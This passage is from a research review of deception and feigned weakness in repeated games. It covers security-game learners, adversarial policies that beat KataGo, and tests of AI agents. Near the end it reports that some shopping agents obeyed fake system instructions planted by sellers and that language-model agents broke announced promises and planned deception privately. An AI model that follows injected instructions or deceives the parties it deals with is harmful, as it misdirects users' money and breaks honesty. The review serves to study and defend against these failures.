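In a tournament with eight algorithms and 11 games, each match lasted 200,000 rounds. As first player against the bully algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learner averaged 0.68 and the bully averaged 0.85. LAFF averaged only 0.55, but the bully's average fell to 0.61. A player who knew the other side was using LAFF would have done best to use LAFF too, since two copies averaged 0.77 and 0.74.

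Those results suggest that LAFF can discourage people from choosing bullies, although it earns less when it plays against one. In three of the games, it also kept falling short of its benchmark against opponents that were not exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that LAFF may punish opponents who gain nothing from their behaviour, and that its fixed standard of fairness may prevent cooperation with players who hold a different but reasonable one.

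### When a leader learns from a deceptive follower

So far the deceiver has moved first and the learner has responded. In security games the order is usually reversed. A defender chooses the probability of guarding each target, and an attacker observes these probabilities before striking. A defender that does not know what the attacker values can try different patrols and watch how the attacker responds. But the attacker can respond as though it had different values.

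Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack. By convention, an attacker with two equally good options takes the one the defender prefers.

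| What the attacker appears to value | Guard's time at A and B | Defender's payoff | Attacker's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3, B at 1 (the truth) | 75%, 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both at 1 | 50%, 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The lie doubles both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. The attacker always behaves as if it values the targets equally, so no test can expose the lie.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in these games can always do best by misleading the defender into playing a maximin strategy, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. The proof excludes what the players gain or lose during the learning stage and assumes that the attacker keeps up the deception afterwards.

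Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a *policy*, which specifies a response to each type of attacker it might seem to face. For example, the defender could decide to guard B only 49% of the time if the attacker seems to value both targets equally. An attacker with those values would then attack B, so the deceiver must do the same to keep up the act. That earns it only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. But this change defeats only one lie. If the attacker instead pretended to value A at 1.1, and the defender believed it, the attacker would still make about 1.43. The policy therefore has to cover all the plausible types together. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a good policy, and a rougher method for when the possible types are unknown. Both significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

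A good policy can deter deception with very little loss to the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and faces one of two equally likely types of poacher. If both types behave honestly, the ranger's average payoff is 0.25. But the first type gains by imitating the second, which lowers the average to 0. The ranger can prevent this by patrolling the first area very slightly more often when the poacher seems to be the second type. A real poacher of the second type then attacks the second area, where an imitator would lose money. The first type is therefore better off being honest, and the ranger's average payoff is 0.2475.

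Sometimes the leader should ignore what it has learned. In one example, the leader earns almost nothing if it believes the follower, but earns 0.5 if it plays the same action against both types of follower. In general games, however, even approximating the best policy can be computationally intractable.

Follower deception can also benefit both players. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the leader will commit to cooperating only if it thinks the follower will cooperate. A follower who would prefer to defect can pretend to value mutual cooperation more than it does, and then cooperate to maintain the pretence. Both players then lose 1 instead of 2. A leader that treated all deception as hostile would miss this benefit.

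*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies how a follower can best deceive the leader in general games, where the leader may learn from the follower's choices or payoffs.

### Deception with a deadline

An attacker that has to lie through real attacks gives up some immediate gain, and it has limited time to make up the loss. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies games of two or three rounds in which both players choose at the same time. The defender starts with a probability for each type of attacker and updates these probabilities after every attack. An attacker lies by choosing a target that is not its best immediate option.

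In the randomly generated games, attackers lied most when the defender was unsure of their type, since a single attack does little to change a confident belief. They lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had almost enough guards to cover every target. They were somewhat more likely to lie in the first round of three-round games than of two-round games, because they had longer to benefit.

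Nguyen and colleagues then compared two defenders, both of which updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One assumed that attackers always took their best immediate option, and it suffered significant losses against deceptive attackers. The other expected attackers to lie when they would benefit, and it lost far less. However, computing the second defender's strategy is slow, taking more than 24 minutes for a game with three rounds and five targets.

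Announcing the patrol probabilities before each round may help the defender guard against deception. For games with two targets, two types of attacker and one guard, Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies, provided the defender does not randomise over which probabilities to announce. They leave larger games to future work.

### Choosing a degree of caution

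An agent with no time to learn, or no list of opponent types, can still decide how much weight to give the possibility that its opponent will act destructively. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes that the agent assume its opponent will, with probability *ε*, do whatever hurts the agent most, and will otherwise best-respond. The agent best-responds to that mixture. When *ε* is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium, and when *ε* is 1, the agent plays maximin.

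Ganzfried's version of chicken makes a crash much worse, with each driver losing 10 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both yield, each gets 0. Going straight is better than yielding only if the opponent goes straight less than 10% of the time. When *ε* is below 10%, the agent can use the equilibrium strategy of yielding 90% of the time. Above 10%, it should always yield.

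A rational opponent can exploit this by feigning recklessness. If it raises the agent's estimate of *ε* from 9% to 11%, the agent will always yield, and the opponent can go straight every time. The agent's expected payoff then falls from −0.1 to −1. An agent that uses a safe equilibrium should therefore be wary of setting *ε* from behaviour that the opponent could have staged.

The strategy can also change in stages. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets:

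| Chance of a destructive opponent (*ε*) | How often the defender guards each target | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31% | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 31% to 57% | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 57% | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The defender loses nothing by being cautious in this game, because it also averages −0.96 when both players follow the equilibrium. Caution would reduce its payoff much more in the prisoner's dilemma.

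A safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five each.

Damer and Gini's method, *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*, also uses a prediction of the opponent's play, along with two settings, *w* and *r*. The agent assumes that the opponent will follow the prediction with probability *w* and will otherwise best-respond to the agent's strategy. The agent then picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff among those whose worst-case payoff is at most *r* below its security value. When *r* is 0, it has to play a maximin strategy, whatever the prediction.

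They illustrate this with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and Lizard. Some pairs of moves give both players a bonus of half a point, and others cost both players half a point, so their interests partly coincide. Suppose the agent predicts Rock:

| Agent's strategy | Payoff if the prediction is right | Payoff against a best-responding opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
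| All five moves equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, Scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The middle strategy does well even against an opponent that knows it, because Rock is then one of the opponent's best replies. An agent that prepared only for the worst case would miss this gain. If the agent allows a risk of 1.5, it uses the middle strategy when *w* is below 0.6 and always plays Spock when *w* is higher. This agrees with the break-even rule. Always playing Spock gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 if the opponent best-responds, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent best-responds is below 40%.

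Accepting a small risk can sometimes lead to much more cooperation. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also takes 1 from the other. In equilibrium both name 1. An agent that commits to 10 will get at least 8 from a best-responding opponent, whose best replies are 9 and 10. Its worst case is 0, only 1 below its security value.

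Damer and Gini's agent sets *w* by comparing how well the moves so far fit the prediction with how well they fit a roughly best-responding opponent. It raises *r* when it earns more than its security value and lowers *r* when it earns less. In 100-round tests, it took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding opponent, which it then exploited. But it reacted slowly when an opponent switched strategy after 50 rounds, because its early success had built up a large risk allowance and led it to infer that the opponent was not best-responding. A hustler would try to produce both effects.

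### What each method assumes and gives up

| Method | What it needs | Cooperation it may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin play | The agent's own payoffs | Everything above the security value |
| No-swap-regret learning | A long game with the same payoffs in every round | Any cooperation that depends on how the opponent will respond later |
| LAFF | Both players' payoffs, a long game and an opponent from one of its classes | Deals with players who have a different standard of fairness |
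| A policy for a learning leader | Usually a list of possible followers, who must know the policy | A small amount with honest followers, if a good policy exists |
| Safe equilibrium | Both players' payoffs and an estimate of *ε* | More as *ε* rises |
| Restricted Stackelberg response with safety | Both players' payoffs and a prediction | More as *r* falls |

The methods also differ in whether the opponent has to know about them for them to work. A no-swap-regret learner limits a strategist's winnings even if the strategist doesn't know about the method. LAFF and the leader's policy, like test-then-punish, work largely by making manipulation unattractive, so an opponent that doesn't know about them may try to manipulate the agent anyway. If that opponent is a program with a fixed strategy, punishing it will not change its behaviour, and the agent may do better by giving in unless other opponents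 are watching.

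## Checking how trained AI agents cope with misleading opponents

The methods in the last two sections come with proofs because their rules are simple enough to analyse. Similar proofs are usually impossible for a large neural network that learned by playing millions of games, so testers have to build opponents that try to beat it. The most thorough tests have been in simulated fighting and the board game Go, where agents with excellent records lost to opponents that looked hopeless.

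### Fighters that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had learned through *self-play*, practising against versions of themselves or their training partners. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's network so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new blocker against it. They rewarded the blocker only for winning, and trained it for less than 3% as long as the runner.

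The new blocker never stood up. It collapsed in a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues call an opponent trained this way an *adversarial policy*. To find out why it worked, they also tried a runner that could not see where the blocker was, and blockers that moved at random or lay limp:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
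|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |
| Random or limp | Under 1% | Not reported |

The runner does better against the adversarial blocker when it cannot see the blocker, so the blocker must be winning through what the runner sees. But strange behaviour alone is not enough, since the random and limp blockers did not win.

The method was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a fighter loses by falling over. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims.

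Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. They blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

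This adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search more positions before each move helped, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
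| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions a move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

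### Defences and the state of Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched 32 positions a move. But after further training against KataGo's improved networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though it now searched 4,096 positions a move.

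*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The table shows results when KataGo or its replacement searched 65,536 positions a move. The December 2023 figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (network of December 2023) | 27% |
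| Practice from attack positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

The two practice figures come from different attackers, so they do not show that KataGo got worse. All four attackers won by capturing rings. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defence, won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

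*ResTNet* (2024) combined a transformer with the older type of network and significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that the combination remained vulnerable. Transformers may become more common in Go anyway, since KataGo's May 2026 update includes experimental support for training them, according to its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

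In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin started with a two-stone handicap and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes how he simplified the board early in the second game and protected his lead. He played cautiously and conventionally, so the match did not test whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

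### A misjudged opponent or an unfamiliar position

An agent can lose to odd play because it draws the wrong conclusion about its opponent, as the hustler's victim does, or because the play leads to situations it never learned to handle. The second explanation fits the Go and fighting results better.

KataGo has no estimate of its opponent's skill for a deceiver to manipulate. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, notes that KataGo's network receives only the last five moves of the game's history. The network therefore has no record of any bad play by its opponent before then. KataGo's mistake is to misjudge the position on the board. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built misjudged rings even on boards much smaller than the standard one. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never explore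 positions that neither copy would choose.

In the fighting games, activity inside the victims' networks was further from normal against the adversary than against an opponent moving at random. But random opponents rarely won, so the adversary must have found the particular unfamiliar situations in which its victim fails.

The KataGo experiments are strong evidence that a good average record can hide a serious weakness, but they do not measure mistaken trust. KataGo misjudged a ring of its own stones as safe, and more suspicion of its opponent would not have corrected that error. Teaching an agent about rings would also not stop it from trusting an opponent who feigns weakness.

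### An agent trained to exploit weak poker players

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise weak players and exploit their weaknesses, which is what a hustler hopes a victim will try to do. The agent first plays an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. It then learns to shift towards a best response, shifting further against more exploitable opponents.

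The agent played Leduc hold'em against 12 fixed opponents it had not met in training, with three trials of 3,000 hands against each. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds (a standard poker betting unit) more per hand than an equilibrium player dealt the same cards. But the gain was 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. Against a player who called too often, the agent did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player, perhaps because it kept bluffing someone who rarely folded.

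The agent also did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play when its opponent played equilibrium. Caen and colleagues describe this small loss as "near-equilibrium safety", but an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit mistakes. In matching pennies, always playing heads breaks even against a fair coin, although it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. None of the 12 weak opponents was pretending to be weak, and the researchers leave opponents that change strategy during a match to future work.

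### Language models facing liars

Several recent experiments tested language models against dishonest opponents. In most, the opponents lied about facts or intentions but did not feign weakness.

In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some AI agents shopped for customers while others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. In the manipulation tests, some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others included fake system instructions telling the shopping agent whom to pay.

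Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, often sent all their payments to businesses that used fake instructions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones. No agent in the market learned from earlier dealings, so a business could not have built up a false reputation and then exploited it.

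In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six repeated games under 126 conditions, with 20 trials of ten rounds for each condition. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke its promises 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in a game that rewarded joint effort. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the private plan described the deception more than 90% of the time.

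When different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. But some broken promises hurt no one. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Their payoffs averaged 2.99 each, compared with 2 in equilibrium. An agent that treated every false announcement as an attack would have misjudged them.

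*Evolving Deception* (2026) also studied lying among agents that bid against one another. The agents deceived in more than 84% of cases without being told they could. Explicitly permitting GPT-5 to deceive led it to make more false claims but did not help it win.

Mistaken suspicion has received less attention. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) paired a language model with an opponent that defected at random. If the opponent defected early on, the model tended to keep defecting. This is weak evidence of mistaken suspicion, because in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to an opponent that ignores what the agent does. A better test would use an opponent that defects by accident but otherwise rewards cooperation, so that continuing to defect would lower the agent's score.

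There is therefore little direct evidence on feigned weakness. None of these experiments put a language model against a capable opponent that played badly on purpose and then stopped. The closest tests used other kinds of agents. Li and Huang's poker program, for example, faced an opponent that offered bait and then punished the response, and the ℵ-IPOMDP receivers faced senders pretending to be random.

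### An evaluation procedure

Testers could start to fill this gap by taking a frozen copy of the agent and a safe strategy to compare it with. If the agent learns during play, the frozen copy includes its learning rule.

1. *Fixed weak opponents.* These measure whether the agent can profit from real errors. They should be new to the agent, and some of their errors should be small.
2. *Hustlers and matching honest fools.* Each hustler copies a particular fool exactly, then switches to its best response. The switch can come after a set number of rounds, when the stakes rise, or when the agent commits itself to exploiting the apparent weakness. The fool carries on as before, so the pair shows both what the agent wins by trusting an honest player and what it loses by trusting a false one.
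3. *Opponents that know the agent's rule.* In a small game, testers can compute the most damaging opponent. The exact method in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* does this for agents that count past actions. In a larger game, they can train an adversary against the agent, and should train a new one after every change to the agent.
4. *Honest players who look suspicious.* Examples are a beginner who concentrates harder when the stakes rise, a learner who improves suddenly, and a cooperator whose moves sometimes go wrong. An agent that stops exploiting or cooperating with them is showing mistaken suspicion.
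5. *The same position with a different history.* If the agent makes the same mistake after its opponent has played well, the earlier weak play did not cause it. This separates KataGo's kind of failure from the hustler's victim's.

Testers should first have language models play the games without conversation. An opponent that can talk might win by lying or by putting instructions in its messages, which would make it hard to tell whether its feigned weakness had any effect.

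Tests that use card games also need to control for luck. *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament between ten language models, used mirrored poker hands, in which the players replay each deal with their cards swapped. It still ran 20,000 hands for each pair of models. It also gave the models the full history of earlier hands, which an agent needs in order to learn about its opponent.

A program known to adapt is a useful control, because a test that cannot detect its learning will not detect a language model's either. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) included such a program alongside three families of language models, in matches of 2,000 hands. The program adapted quickly to an easily exploited opponent, but in Leduc hold'em it did worse in the second half of its matches against a near-equilibrium player. The program's model of its opponent did not account for how that player's actions depended on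 its cards, and the best response to this model was exploitable.

### Which results to report

Average winnings against fixed opponents cannot show that an agent is safe, because those opponents never change their play to punish its mistakes. The table gives the expected totals for three agents over 100 rounds of matching pennies. The first tosses a fair coin. The second uses fictitious play, choosing heads when the counts are equal. The third plays heads until it has lost ten rounds, then tosses a coin for the rest of the game. The hustler plays 50 heads and then 50 tails.

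| Agent | Fool who always plays heads | Fool who plays heads 60% of the time | Hustler | Opponent that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | +100 | About +16 | 0 | −100 |
| Heads until ten losses | +100 | +5 | +40 | −10 |

Against the two fools, fictitious play has the highest average, at about 58. Someone who tested the agents only against the fools would therefore choose fictitious play, which can lose every round. The agent that stops after ten losses averages 52.5, and its expected loss is never more than 10. It scores about 11 less than fictitious play against the second fool, because that fool's occasional tails eventually bring it to its loss limit.

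An average score can hide an agent's losses to deceivers even when the test includes a few of them. If 19 opponents each lose 1 a round to the agent and the twentieth wins 1 a round from it, the agent still gains an average of 0.9 a round. That figure is useful only if the agent will meet the same mix of opponents in practice, and more people will exploit the agent once they know how to beat it. A Go expert learned to beat KataGo from game records alone.

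Testers should report the result against each opponent separately, as a gain or loss compared with safe play. For hustlers, which fake irrationality and then switch to exploiting the agent, they should also report the total lost after the switch and the number of rounds before the agent stopped trusting them. For honest fools, which really are irrational, they should report how much the agent could have gained but missed through caution, and how often it wrongly treated them as deceivers.

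When the opponent knows the rule, the main figure is the agent's worst expected loss. If the opponent was trained, that figure is only the largest loss found so far, so readers need to know how much computing power the search used and how many games were played. An opponent that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of nearly 6%, and a more determined opponent could do far better, as KataGo's developers found.
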